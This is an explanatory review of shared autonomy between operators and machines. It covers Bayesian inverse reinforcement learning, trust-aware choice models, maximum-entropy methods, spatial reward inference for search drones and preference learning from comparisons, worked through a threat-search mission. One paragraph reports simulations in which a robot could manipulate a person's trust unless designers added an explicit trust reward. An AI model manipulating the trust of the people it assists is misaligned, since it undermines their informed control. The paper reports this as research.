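# Learning an operator's priorities from simulated missions and assisting under partial observability

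## The problem, the basic concepts and an example mission

In shared control, a person, called the operator, and a machine both influence what happens in a task. For example, a wheelchair user steers a robot arm with a joystick while software corrects the motion, or a searcher decides how to enter a building after a computer has offered advice. Much of the literature calls this shared autonomy. To be useful, the machine has to account for what the operator wants and what condition the operator is in, but operators seldom state either. One approach treats both as unknown. Software estimates operators' priorities from their decisions in simulated missions, keeps a probability distribution over whatever it cannot observe during a live mission, and picks the help with the best expected result.

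### The search mission

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) describes a mission small enough to work through by hand. An operator searches a series of sites for threats. Before each search, a drone scans the site and reports a threat level, in effect the probability that a threat is inside. A recommender system (the machine, from here on) then advises the operator either to send in an armoured robot or to go in without it, and the operator decides. The robot protects the operator's health but takes time to deploy, and the team wants to avoid injury and finish quickly.

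In the computer-game version, the operator has 25 minutes for 40 sites, 23 of which contain a threat. Meeting a threat without protection removes 5 health points. Deploying the armoured robot takes about 15 seconds, so an operator who deployed it at every site would spend about 10 of the 25 minutes on deployment.

For calculations, Bhat and colleagues use rounder numbers. Meeting a threat unprotected and using the armoured robot each carry a penalty of 10, and there is no penalty otherwise. Let w be the weight the operator puts on health, between 0 and 1, and 1 − w the weight on time. If the probability of a threat is p, going in unprotected has an expected penalty of 10 × w × p, while using the armoured robot has a penalty of 10 × (1 − w). The armoured robot is therefore the better choice when p is greater than (1 − w)/w. This threshold is 0.43 for an operator with w = 0.7 and 0.11 for one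 with w = 0.9. At w = 0.5 or below, the operator never gains by using the armoured robot.

So at a site with a threat probability of 0.3, the right recommendation differs between operators, and the machine does not observe w. Asking operators about their priorities is of limited help. Before each mission, Bhat and colleagues had participants move a slider between saving health and saving time, but the slider's position does not give the number of seconds a health point is worth, and the recommendation depends on that exchange rate.

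The machine also cannot see the operator's present state, including how far they trust its advice, how heavy their workload is and what they intend to do next. Trust makes the operator's priorities harder to infer from their choices. Bhat and colleagues model trust as the probability that the operator accepts a recommendation without weighing the two options independently. An operator with trust 0.9 therefore accepts at least nine recommendations in ten on average, whatever their w, so acceptance alone reveals little about what they value. Trust also changes from site to site as recommendations turn out well or badly, whereas the simplest models hold w fixed for the whole mission.

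Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that the mission leaves out a lot. It has two objectives and two actions, while real reconnaissance involves many more of each, and most people probably favour health before they start. The mission illustrates the methods well but is less useful for judging how they would scale.

### Four forms of shared control

In the search mission, the machine recommends actions to the operator. Operators and machines also share control by blending their inputs, switching modes and dividing the task. The form of shared control matters for inference because it determines what the machine can observe.

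In blending, operator and machine each issue a command and the system carries out a weighted average. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the usual formula:

executed command = (1 − α) × operator's command + α × machine's command

The operator has full control when α = 0, and the machine has full control when α = 1. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) had 18 people steer a Kinova robot arm by joystick towards objects on a table. Their software scores each object by how well the joystick direction matches a straight move towards it (weight 0.3) and how near the gripper is to it (weight 0.7). A higher best score increases α, up to a limit of 0.8, so the user always keeps some control. Blending is still used with current robot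 models. *SAPS* (2026), which credits Dragan and Srinivasa with formalising the idea, blends a person's remote control with a pretrained vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and instructions into robot motion.

If the operator steers left around a tree and the machine steers right, the average of their commands leads into the tree. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) make the general point that a system that combines two commands without evaluating the result can fail catastrophically, even if each command would have succeeded alone.

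Switching gives one party authority at a time, which avoids averaging the two parties' commands. *Flip Co-op* (2025) notes that designers have made the switch depend on the operator's workload, trust or performance. *Offline Risk-sensitive RL with Partial Observability to Enhance Performance in Human-Robot Teaming* (Angelotti, Lounis and colleagues, 2024) uses the Firefighter Robot Game, in which an operator and a robot have ten minutes to put out fires among nine trees. An automated controller switches the robot between two modes. In manual mode, the operator drives it, aims the water and watches the battery. In automatic mode, the robot recharges, refills its tank and drives to the nearest burning tree on its own, so the operator can attend to a leaking water pool that only a person can repair.

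Blending and switching differ little mathematically. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) treats switching as blending with a weight that changes abruptly instead of gradually. The difference is larger for a machine that is learning about its operator, because it has no driving to learn from while the operator isn't driving.

When a task is divided, the operator and the machine work on separate parts at the same time. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues used a gift-wrapping job in which the user wraps one box while the robot has to stamp a different one. The robot can start on a box that the user's movements suggest they are unlikely to take, without being sure which one they will take. A single motion can also be divided. Farhadi and colleagues describe arrangements in which the person positions a gripper and the robot controls its orientation or the force of the grasp.

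Finally, a machine that recommends can affect the mission only through the operator's decisions. Bhat and colleagues contrast this with supervisory control, where a robot works and a person may interrupt it. To predict the effect of its advice, a recommender needs some model of when the operator will accept it. It also has little evidence to work with. The search mission yields one yes-or-no decision at each of forty sites, while the joystick system of Javdani, Admoni and colleagues updates its estimate fifty times a second.

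### States, policies and beliefs

The standard model of decisions whose effects play out over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. T(s, a, s′) is the probability of ending in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking that action in that state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the present state and action, earlier history does not help predict what comes next. An MDP allows any amount of uncertainty about what an action will do, but it assumes that the current state is known.

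That last condition fails in shared control because the decision-maker cannot directly observe trust and priorities. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops the condition and instead gives the decision-maker observations that are only probabilistically related to the state. Adding these observations and a discount factor γ for later rewards gives the tuple (S, A, T, Ω, O, R, γ). The search mission fits this tuple as follows.

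| Element | Meaning | In the search mission |
|---|---|---|
| S | States | Site number, health and time left, whether a threat is inside, the operator's trust and health weight w |
| A | The machine's actions | Recommend the armoured robot, or recommend going without |
| T | Transition probabilities T(s, a, s′) | How health, time and trust change after a site |
| Ω | Possible observations | The drone's threat level, the operator's decision, any trust rating the operator gives |
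| O | Observation probabilities O(s′, a, o): the chance of observing o after action a leads to s′ | How often an operator with a given w and trust accepts; how often the drone reports a high level for an empty site |
| R | Reward | Minus the weighted loss of health and time |
| γ | Discount factor, between 0 and 1 | How much later sites count against the present one |

A joint state combines the mission with the operator's hidden variables. Bhat and colleagues used a simpler model, an MDP with trust as its only state variable. The machine keeps its estimate of w separately and plugs in the average. Putting w and trust into one hidden state takes more computation, but it lets the machine represent that an operator who keeps accepting may be either cautious or merely trusting.

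A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. In a mission with a fixed end, the policy generally depends on how many steps remain. At the last site, for instance, the machine has no reason to give advice to influence future trust, and Bhat and colleagues have it maximise the immediate reward there.

In a POMDP the policy cannot take the state as its input, so it takes a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states the system might be in. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that, if the model is correct and the machine computes the belief properly, the belief contains everything in the past observations and actions that is relevant to the present state, so the machine does not need to keep the observations and actions themselves.

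Kaelbling and colleagues argue that a decision-maker has to take its own uncertainty into account instead of simply acting on the most probable state. The search mission shows how this can change a recommendation. Suppose the machine gives 60% probability to an operator with w = 0.4 and 40% to one with w = 0.9, and the threat probability is 0.8. For the more probable operator, the expected loss is 3.2 for going in unprotected and 6 for using the armoured robot, so a machine that acted on its best guess would advise against the robot. For the other operator, the losses are 7.2 and 1. Averaged over the machine's belief, they are 4.8 and 4.0, so the machine should recommend the robot if the operator will follow the advice.

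The costs in that example come from a reward that is a weighted sum of objectives:

R = −w × (health cost) − (1 − w) × (time cost)

With more objectives, the formula has more terms and more weights. These weights are the operator's priorities in the technical sense, and they have meaning only relative to the units of cost. If the designer had set the cost of using the armoured robot at 20 instead of 10, the same behaviour from the operator whose threshold was 0.43 would correspond to w = 0.82 instead of 0.7. A weighted sum also trades objectives off at the same rate throughout the mission, so losing the last few health points counts no more than losing the first few, though real operators may well think differently.

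The machine also does not have to adopt the operator's weights. Bhat and colleagues give the operator and the machine separate sets of weights, so the machine can learn what the operator values and still base its recommendations on its designer's priorities.

### Where the ideas come from

The mathematics of hidden states comes from control theory and operations research. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, studied a controller with only partial information about the state. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* shows how to compute the best policy for a fixed number of remaining steps, with machine maintenance as its example. In 1998, Kaelbling and colleagues presented this body of work to artificial intelligence researchers and added their own exact solution algorithm. The inference of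 priorities has a separate origin. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) reversed the usual planning problem by seeking the reward function behind observed optimal behaviour. They first characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, combined the two approaches for a jointly controlled robot arm. The user's goal is the hidden state, the joystick inputs are the observations, and a model of the user, typically learned from demonstrations, connects them. Most earlier systems predicted one goal and then assisted only with that goal. Javdani and his co-authors also cite Fern and Tadepalli's work on assistants that suggest actions for a person to accept or reject, which resembles the search mission more closely than the robot arm does.

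### From recorded missions to a live one

The full design has a learning stage and a live stage. In the learning stage, operators carry out simulated missions while software records each situation, what the machine did and what the operator chose. The designers use these records to estimate how people with given priorities tend to choose, how priorities vary between operators, and how hidden variables such as trust or workload change and affect what can be observed. In the live stage, the machine starts with these estimates as its prior, updates its belief after each observation of the new operator, and uses the policy to choose how to help based on that belief.

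Angelotti and colleagues followed this sequence in the firefighter game. They collected data from 18 operators, who each played four missions at no real risk, 72 in total. Every ten seconds the system chose the robot's mode at random. This assisted the operators poorly but produced useful data, because if the mode had always followed the operator's workload, nobody could have separated their effects. The researchers fitted a POMDP whose hidden variable was whether the human-robot team was performing well at that moment, then tested the resulting policy with 26 people. The reward was the number of fires put out, which was the same for everyone, so the design addresses the operator's state but not their priorities. Bhat and colleagues did learn priorities, but during the mission itself, and in their simulations the machine began with every value of w equally likely. Recorded missions from earlier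 operators could have given it a better initial estimate.

The reasons for using simulation are mostly practical. Angelotti and colleagues note that collecting data from people can be expensive, slow and possibly dangerous. To learn w, the machine needs data on what operators do when the threat is serious and protection is slow, and in a game, a bad choice only loses them five points. A designer can also repeat the conditions. Each of the 24 participants in the search-mission experiment completed three missions with the same overall share of threats and a different version of the machine in each, which would be impossible in a real search. The designer also knows which sites held a threat, including those where the operator's precautions made no difference.

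Simulation can also mean replacing the operator with a program that makes choices by formula, as Bhat and colleagues did before they recruited anyone. Such runs take little effort and show how a method behaves if the formula is right, but testing whether people follow the formula requires human players. Their participants were university students protecting a soldier on a screen, and the weight someone gives to health in a game may not be the one they would act on in a building with a real threat inside.

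## Inferring priorities from decisions during a mission

In the search mission, the machine must infer the operator's health weight w from forty decisions. This kind of inference is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Bayesian IRL suits this mission well because it gives a probability for every candidate weight, and the machine needs those probabilities to judge how much harm a mistake about the operator would do. Ramachandran and Amir proposed Bayesian IRL in 2007. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that compares IRL with older methods from economics, Rawat and Rust (2026) credit them with the first likelihood-based approach in the field.

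### Updating a belief about weights

Bayesian IRL starts with a set of candidate weights and a prior, which gives each candidate a probability before the operator has done anything. It also needs a choice model, a formula for how likely an operator with a given weight is to make each decision. When the operator decides at a site, the machine multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability that an operator with that weight would have decided the same way. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

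posterior(w) = prior(w) × P(decision | w) ÷ (sum of the same product over all candidates)

The posterior after one site serves as the prior for the next.

A designer who knows nothing about operators can start with equal probabilities. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) also built a better-informed prior. They ran the algorithm from equal probabilities on missions recorded in an earlier study, then averaged the results into a distribution for the general population.

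The outcome of a decision doesn't affect the update. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that, in general, the probabilities of what happens next don't depend on the reward, so they cancel when the machine rescales. An operator who goes in unprotected and gets hurt therefore gives the same evidence about w as one who makes the same choice and finds an empty room.

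To combine many decisions, the machine multiplies their probabilities together. This assumes that each decision is independent of the others once the values of the options are fixed, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states explicitly. Because of this independence, the records can have gaps. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the ability to use partial or non-contiguous demonstrations among the method's advantages, along with its tolerance of people who choose imperfectly. But if an operator stops paying attention for ten sites, the machine will count the ten careless decisions as separate pieces of evidence about w.

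### The softmax choice model

Most of this work uses the softmax, or Boltzmann, choice model. For an operator deciding without advice, it gives

P(a) = exp(κ × E[R(a)]) ÷ (sum of exp(κ × E[R(a′)]) over all options a′)

where E[R(a)] is the expected reward of option a by the operator's own weights and κ is the rationality coefficient. With two options, only the difference in expected reward matters. If the options are equally good, the operator picks each half the time, and as the gap widens the better option becomes more likely.

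The coefficient κ controls how quickly that happens. At κ = 0 the operator chooses at random, so decisions carry no information about w. When κ is very large the operator almost never picks the worse option, so a single decision can practically eliminate a candidate, even the true one if the operator made a mistake. The value of κ is meaningful only relative to the units of cost, since doubling every cost and halving κ leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

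Bayesian IRL usually treats the randomness as error. The operator meant to choose the better option and sometimes failed. Rawat and Rust point out that economists have long used the same formula, which they call the multinomial logit, but assume that people always choose what is best for them and respond to circumstances the observer can't see. An operator who sends the armoured robot to a site with a low threat level may have made a mistake, or may have heard a noise inside. Both explanations are equally consistent with a low κ, but an assistive machine should correct the operator if it was a mistake and listen to them if they heard something.

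In general Bayesian IRL, the softmax exponent uses an option's value over the whole remaining task, assuming the best choices afterwards. The search-mission model of Bhat and colleagues uses only the expected reward at the present site. This simplification makes the calculation easy, but if an operator becomes more careful as their health runs down, the model will wrongly infer that their priorities have changed.

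### Decisions made after advice

Operators in the search mission decide after hearing advice, so Bhat and colleagues combine the softmax with trust t, the probability of simply following it. An operator who doesn't simply follow it chooses by softmax, which may still lead to the advised action. If q(w) is the softmax probability of the advised action for an operator with health weight w, then

P(accept) = t + (1 − t) × q(w)

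P(refuse) = (1 − t) × (1 − q(w))

They call this the bounded rationality disuse model.

Suppose w is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 with equal probability, the time weight is 1 − w, both costs are 10, the threat probability is 0.4, κ = 1 and t = 0.5. Sending the robot costs 10 × (1 − w), or 8, 5 and 2 for the three candidates. Going without it has an expected cost of 4 × w, or 0.8, 2 and 3.2. Only the operator with w = 0.8 is better off with the robot. The softmax turns these cost differences into the probabilities in the second column below.

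| Health weight w | Chance of sending the robot by own choice | Posterior if the operator sends it against advice | Posterior if the operator sends it on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0007 | 0.001 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.058 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.769 | 0.941 | 0.46 |

If the machine advised going without the robot and the operator sends it anyway, the decision can't be due to trust in the machine. The probability of this decision is half the figure in the second column, because the operator must first disregard the advice. This factor of one half is the same for every candidate value of w, so it cancels, and the machine assigns a probability of 94% to w being 0.8.

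If the machine had advised sending the robot, half of all operators would have sent it whatever their priorities. The probabilities of the decision would then be 0.500, 0.524 and 0.884, which are much closer together, and the probability of w = 0.8 would rise only from 0.33 to 0.46. In this model the probability of accepting advice is always between t and 1, so one acceptance cannot favour one candidate over another by more than a factor of 1/t. That limit is 2 here and 1.11 at t = 0.9. The refusal in the example favours 0.8 over 0.2 by a factor of about 1,000, and it would take about twelve acceptances like this one to separate them as strongly.

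A wrong estimate of trust therefore distorts what the machine learns from acceptances but not from refusals, provided the machine uses the same t for every candidate. If it underestimates trust, it treats deference as evidence of the operator's preferences. Suppose a machine recommends the robot at ten sites like the one above to an operator with w = 0.2 and a true trust of 0.9. The operator has about a 35% chance of accepting all ten times. If that happens, a machine that assumed t = 0.5 would assign a 99% probability to w = 0.8, even though the operator is the least cautious of the three. With the correct trust value, it would assign 52%. If the operator then refused the robot at an eleventh site, the machine that assumed t = 0.5 would still assign 96% to w = 0.8, because an operator with that w would also refuse nearly a quarter of the time when deciding independently.

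Overestimating trust does less damage, but it makes the machine learn less than it could from an acceptance. If the machine assumes t = 0.9 in the original example, an acceptance raises the probability of w = 0.8 only from 0.33 to 0.35.

In the simulations of Bhat and colleagues, the machine estimates the parameters of the operator's trust by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the data most probable. This estimate depends on w, because in their model trust rises when the recommended action turned out at least as well as the alternative by the operator's own weights. An error about w can therefore produce an error about trust, which then affects the next update of w. A machine that also adopts the weights it has inferred could make matters worse by recommending the robot more often and treating each polite acceptance as confirmation of those weights.

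In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) contrast the model's treatment of distrust with that of an earlier "reverse-psychology" model, in which an operator who doesn't follow the advice does the opposite. Under the earlier model, the machine could learn nothing about w from whether an operator accepts its advice, because acceptance depends only on trust. Guo, Shi and Yang had also found, in simulations with the reverse-psychology model, that a robot could manipulate a person's trust unless its designers added an explicit reward for gaining trust. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues argue that the newer model removes this problem as long as the human's and robot's values are aligned.

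### Using the posterior

In the example, the mean weight that Bhat and colleagues use in their planner starts at 0.5. It rises to 0.78 if the operator sends the robot against advice and to 0.56 if they send it on advice. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) supports using the mean to compare options, citing a result of Ramachandran and Amir that planning with the mean reward minimises the expected loss from having the wrong reward. In the search mission, this follows because the cost is a weighted sum, so averaging the costs over the candidate values of w gives the same number as computing the cost once at the average w.

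The shortcut fails when the machine predicts what the operator will do, because the softmax is nonlinear. Before any decision in the example, the mean weight is 0.5, and an operator with that weight sends the robot unprompted about 5% of the time. Averaged over all three candidates, the chance is 27%. A recommender that plans with only the mean therefore greatly underestimates how often the operator will act unprompted, even though it ranks the options correctly.

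With a single weight, the machine can store the posterior as a list of probabilities. Bhat, Lyons and their co-authors say in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences* that their method extends to more objectives but requires more computation. A list with 100 values for each of four independent weights has 100 million entries. Ramachandran and Amir avoided such lists by using a random walk, which *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes as a way to approximate the posterior by sampling. At each step, the program proposes a set of weights near its current one. If the new set is more probable, the program moves to it. If the new set is less probable, the program moves to it with a probability equal to the new set's posterior probability divided by the current set's. Over time, the program visits each set of weights in proportion to that set's posterior probability.

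In the general method, the program must solve a planning problem for every proposed set of weights, because the values of the options depend on the weights. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) observed that people therefore typically used Bayesian IRL only for problems with few dimensions, often with a handful of hand-designed features. The search mission is such a problem, and because its choice model depends only on the current site, the machine does not have to solve a planning problem during the update.

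### Earlier and rival estimators

Ng and Russell's method returns a set of rewards instead of a probability distribution. If the operator behaves optimally, each option they choose must be at least as good as the alternatives. When the reward is a weighted sum, this is a linear constraint on the weights. An operator who sends the robot at a threat level of 0.4 must have w of at least 0.714. If the same operator goes without it at 0.3, w can be at most 0.769. Any w between these bounds is consistent with both decisions.

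From this set, Ng and Russell prefer rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. In this example, w = 0.74 maximizes the narrower of the two margins. This rule is somewhat arbitrary, but a bigger problem is that the method can fail when people are inconsistent. If the operator also goes in unprotected at a threat level of 0.5, w has to be below 0.667, and no weight satisfies all three constraints. The softmax can still fit that record, since it treats one of the decisions as less likely instead of impossible. According to Rawat and Rust, Ziebart and colleagues similarly objected that margin methods in general require the demonstration to be clearly better than the alternatives, whereas real demonstrations are noisy and the features leave out things the person cared about.

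The two approaches are closely related. Rawat and Rust report that Ramachandran and Amir recovered the maximum-margin method as a special case of their own by taking the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. This prior favours rewards with mostly zero entries, so anyone who uses the margin rule is making an unstated assumption about priorities.

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng changed the goal to finding a policy that produces the same average feature totals as the expert, discounted over time. In the search mission, the features would be health lost and time spent. If the operator's reward is any weighted sum of those two, a policy that matches both totals earns the same reward as the operator, so the machine doesn't need to learn the weights. The algorithm finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin, then computes the best policy for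 those weights and adds it to the collection. It repeats these steps until the margin is small.

Matching the totals works well for a robot that has to imitate someone. It is less useful to a recommender. To give advice at sites with different threat levels, a recommender needs to know how much time the operator would spend to save a given amount of health. Rawat and Rust note that matching the totals does not determine the weights uniquely, which is a general problem in IRL. The totals are also noisy over a short record. Whether an operator loses health by going in unprotected at a threat level of 0.3 is mostly luck, and a few unlucky sites make a cautious operator look careless. Bayesian IRL avoids this noise because it ignores outcomes.

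Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 maximum-entropy method also matches feature totals. Many distributions over whole courses of action can match them, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that assumes least beyond the totals. The probability of a course of action then grows exponentially with its reward, and the method returns one set of weights and a softmax-like prediction of behaviour. To find the weights, a program repeatedly computes the behaviour the model predicts with the current weights, compares the resulting totals with the operator's, and adjusts the weights in proportion to the difference.

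The original method goes wrong when outcomes are uncertain because it scores complete outcomes, including the part that chance decides, and so partly treats good luck as something the operator chose. Suppose an operator with w = 0.8 is at a site with a threat probability of 0.4, and κ is fixed at 1. Going in unprotected and finding nothing has no penalty, so this outcome scores 0.6 × exp(0) = 0.6. Sending the robot scores exp(−2), or 0.14. The model predicts that the operator will go in unprotected 82% of the time, although this is the worse option and the ordinary softmax gives 23%. If an operator actually sent the robot at half of such sites, the original formula would put w at about 0.95 instead of 0.71. Rawat and Rust describe this as a risk-seeking bias. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues corrected it with maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the person's choices.

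For one-site decisions like those in the search mission, the corrected method uses the same softmax as Bhat and colleagues. If the designer doesn't require the weights to add up to 1, their sum is the rationality coefficient, so the method estimates the operator's consistency and priorities together. But it can fail if the operator is too consistent. For the two decisions at 0.4 and 0.3, the fit keeps improving as the weights grow, so there is no best estimate unless the designer adds a prior or a penalty on large weights.

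The methods differ more when one choice leads to others. Suppose a searcher can take a corridor that doesn't branch or one that later splits into two passages, and all three routes are equally good. The usual Bayesian IRL model splits the first choice evenly, so the unbranched corridor has a probability of 1/2 and each passage 1/4. Maximum causal entropy gives each route 1/3. Rawat and Rust count the Bayesian model's uneven route probabilities, or "label bias", against it. Which model is closer to how people choose is an empirical question. A person who picks a corridor before thinking about what lies beyond it would behave more like the Bayesian model.

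The classic maximum-entropy algorithm also needs a list of all possible states and a known model of how they change. Later methods replaced hand-designed features with neural networks and estimated the totals from samples. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fit a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips. With only forty decisions by one person, a small model and a good prior matter more than scale.

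### From one weight to a map

Operators often care about where the machine goes, and these priorities can be represented as a map. *Human-Centered Autonomy for UAS Target Search* (Ray, Laouar and colleagues, 2023) presents a planner for drones that look for missing people. The planner divides the area into a grid and describes each cell by its distance from features such as trails, streams and buildings. As in the search mission, the reward is a weighted sum, in this case of the features of the cell the drone visits. The operator helps the machine estimate the weights by marking features as priorities, sketching areas with instructions such as "search north of the bridge", and placing points to visit or avoid.

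The resulting map supplies rewards for a POMDP in which the missing person's location is hidden. The drone earns each cell's reward the first time it visits, loses 1 per step and gains 1,000 for finding the person. The reward for finding the person has to exceed the highest value on the map, or the drone would tend to visit the places the operator values most and ignore evidence about where the person is.

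Five rescuers supplied inputs on paper maps for a fictional search for a missing fisherman, and the researchers ran 400 simulated flights with each rescuer's inputs. The planner found the target in 57.6% of flights on average. A baseline that flew to the marked points and then swept the sketched areas and the rest of the map in straight lines found it in 39.1%. The planner did better for every rescuer, by 5 to 31 percentage points. It also collected about 15 times as much reward per step, but this comparison favors the planner because the reward includes the map that only the planner was designed to follow.

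A search expert helped the researchers decide where the simulated target might be, which matters for interpreting the result. A rescuer may mark a stream because they think the fisherman is there, but the planner treats the mark as a preference for visiting the stream rather than as information about the hidden target. So the flights can show that rescuers' inputs help a drone search, but not that the inferred weights are their priorities.

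Ray, Pandey and Ahmed (2026), in *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments*, turned the inference part of the earlier planner into an interactive tool called RINAO and tested it more directly. As in that planner, the probability that an operator marks a cell with reward r as a place to visit is exp(r) ÷ (1 + exp(r)). This is the softmax with two options, a coefficient of 1 and a value of zero for not marking the cell.

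RINAO adds an accuracy parameter, set at 0.9, which allows a 10% chance that the operator meant the opposite of what they marked. One mistaken point can shift the odds between two sets of weights by at most a factor of nine. The search mission's choice model has no such parameter. If it made the same allowance for slips in the operator's choices, sending the robot against advice would raise the probability of w = 0.8 to 0.75 in the worked example, instead of 0.94.

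The prior strongly influences the estimated weights when there are few inputs. An ordinary map feature starts with a mean weight of 0 and a lot of uncertainty. A feature created by an instruction starts at 1.5, and one that the operator has marked as a priority starts at 6 with less uncertainty. The program finds the most probable weights and fits a bell curve around them, setting its width by how sharply the probability falls away. This method, called a Laplace approximation, is much faster than a random walk. Ray and colleagues tuned the accuracy parameter and priors by hand, using data from the earlier study and some pilot tests.

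Ten public safety workers with a median of 13.5 years' experience tried the tool on a scenario about an overdue backpacker in 39 square kilometres of Colorado wilderness. For comparison, the researchers gave Abbeel and Ng's method the same map features and sketches, plus flight paths each participant drew. They then checked both sets of inferred weights against what the participants said and chose.

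| Measure | RINAO | Abbeel and Ng's method | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with features the participant listed and ranked unprompted | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.0098 |
| Agreement with the participant's ranking of given features | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Agreement with choices between pairs of routes | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Value of the participant's own route relative to the computed best route | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.065 |
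| Error in rating 21 locations (lower is better) | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.02 |
| Computing time | 1.74 s | 13.97 s | not reported |

RINAO did roughly as well as the older method with far less work from the operator, needing only about 1.6% as many input points as the flight paths contained. This seems to be the best-supported result. Drawing a path is also an awkward way to express a priority. One participant said, "It's hard to choose a single flight path that I would follow."

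The evidence that RINAO infers priorities more accurately is weaker. Its clearest advantage is in the location ratings, but that measure divides each squared error by the method's own estimate of its uncertainty, so a method can improve its score by reporting more uncertainty. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may come from how the two methods handle uncertainty. Both methods agreed poorly with the features that participants listed themselves. Several participants cared about peaks and ridges, which were missing from the map data, so neither method could estimate weights for them.

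The participants also used the tool very differently. One gave a single instruction, two priorities and six points, while another gave nine instructions, ten priorities and 190 points. A third revised their inputs 17 times after seeing the map RINAO had inferred, so some of the agreement may come from people learning how to get the map they wanted. No drone flew in the study, and RINAO doesn't carry its inferences over from one set of inputs to the next. Ray and colleagues suggest that later versions should learn from repeated sessions with the same person, since operators may disagree about what distance counts as "near".

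## Comparing missions and choosing which ones to simulate

Every simulated mission is recorded, so designers can learn the operator's priorities from decisions during play and also by having the operator watch two recordings and say which mission went better. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, point out that demonstrations are hard to collect and often fail to match what people want, while picking one of two recordings is among the simplest forms of feedback. In the search mission, for example, an operator with a few seconds to decide may nervously send the armoured robot, then watch the replay and call that choice a waste of time.

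### From comparisons to weights

The usual formula for such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(κ × R(A)) ÷ (exp(κ × R(A)) + exp(κ × R(B)))

R(A) is the total reward in recording A, calculated with the operator's own weights. This is the softmax choice model again, with whole recordings as the options.

Suppose that in recording A the team met three threats unprotected and used the robot twelve times, while in recording B it met five and used the robot eight times. With both costs at 10, R(A) − R(B) = 60w − 40, so an operator prefers A if their health weight w is above 0.67. Suppose w is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. With κ = 0.1, the operator picks A with probability 0.06, 0.27 or 0.69, respectively. If the operator picks A, the probability that w = 0.8 rises from 0.33 to 0.68.

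The κ in this example is a tenth of the value used earlier for single decisions. Because rewards add up over a mission, the formula would make all three answers nearly certain at κ = 1, and people seem unlikely to judge long recordings so precisely. Hejna and Sadigh note that a longer excerpt can give more information per answer, but the answers may be noisier.

With many comparisons, a program can look for the weights that make the operator's answers most probable. For a weighted sum this is ordinary logistic regression. The log-odds of picking A are

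10κw × (extra injuries in B) − 10κ(1 − w) × (extra robot uses in A)

The regression estimates the two coefficients, 10κw and 10κ(1 − w). Their sum gives κ and their ratio gives w. This only works if the pairs involve different trade-offs. If the choice in every pair is between two more injuries and four more uses of the robot, the answers determine only one combination of the coefficients, and κ and w cannot be estimated separately.

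Luck also affects what is learned from comparisons, because the Bradley–Terry model scores the outcomes in each recording, whereas Bayesian IRL ignores how a decision turned out. Suppose a careful team uses the robot twelve times and still suffers one injury, while a reckless team uses it twice and suffers none. An operator who judges the quality of the decisions may well prefer the careful team. But that team did worse on both total health and total time, so no value of w makes it the better choice, and the operator's sensible answer counts as a mistake under the model. If operators judge recordings by expected injuries, a designer could avoid this by scoring each recording the same way, using the drone's threat levels to calculate the expected injuries.

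### Inverse Preference Learning

In the standard method for larger problems, a neural network learns a reward function from the comparisons, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy to maximise it. Errors in the reward function carry over into the policy. Hejna and Sadigh's Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) algorithm removes the separate reward network.

It relies on the Q-function, which gives the expected total reward for taking an action in a state and following a given policy afterwards. If the policy is fixed, each reward function corresponds to exactly one Q-function, and a program can convert one into the other:

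r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × E[V(s′)]

V(s′) is the value of the next state under the policy. IPL starts with an arbitrary Q-function and uses this equation to calculate the reward that Q implies for each step of two excerpts. It adds up the rewards in each excerpt, puts the two totals into the Bradley–Terry formula, and adjusts Q to make the person's choice more probable. It then updates V towards the value of better actions and repeats. The resulting Q-function fits the comparisons and supplies a policy.

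The comparisons alone don't limit Q, because adding the same amount to the reward at every step raises Q without changing any choice between excerpts of equal length. The estimates can therefore keep growing, so Hejna and Sadigh penalise large squared rewards. Without the penalty, the benchmark score fell from 74 to 10 on a hopping task and from 58 to 14 on a task with a can.

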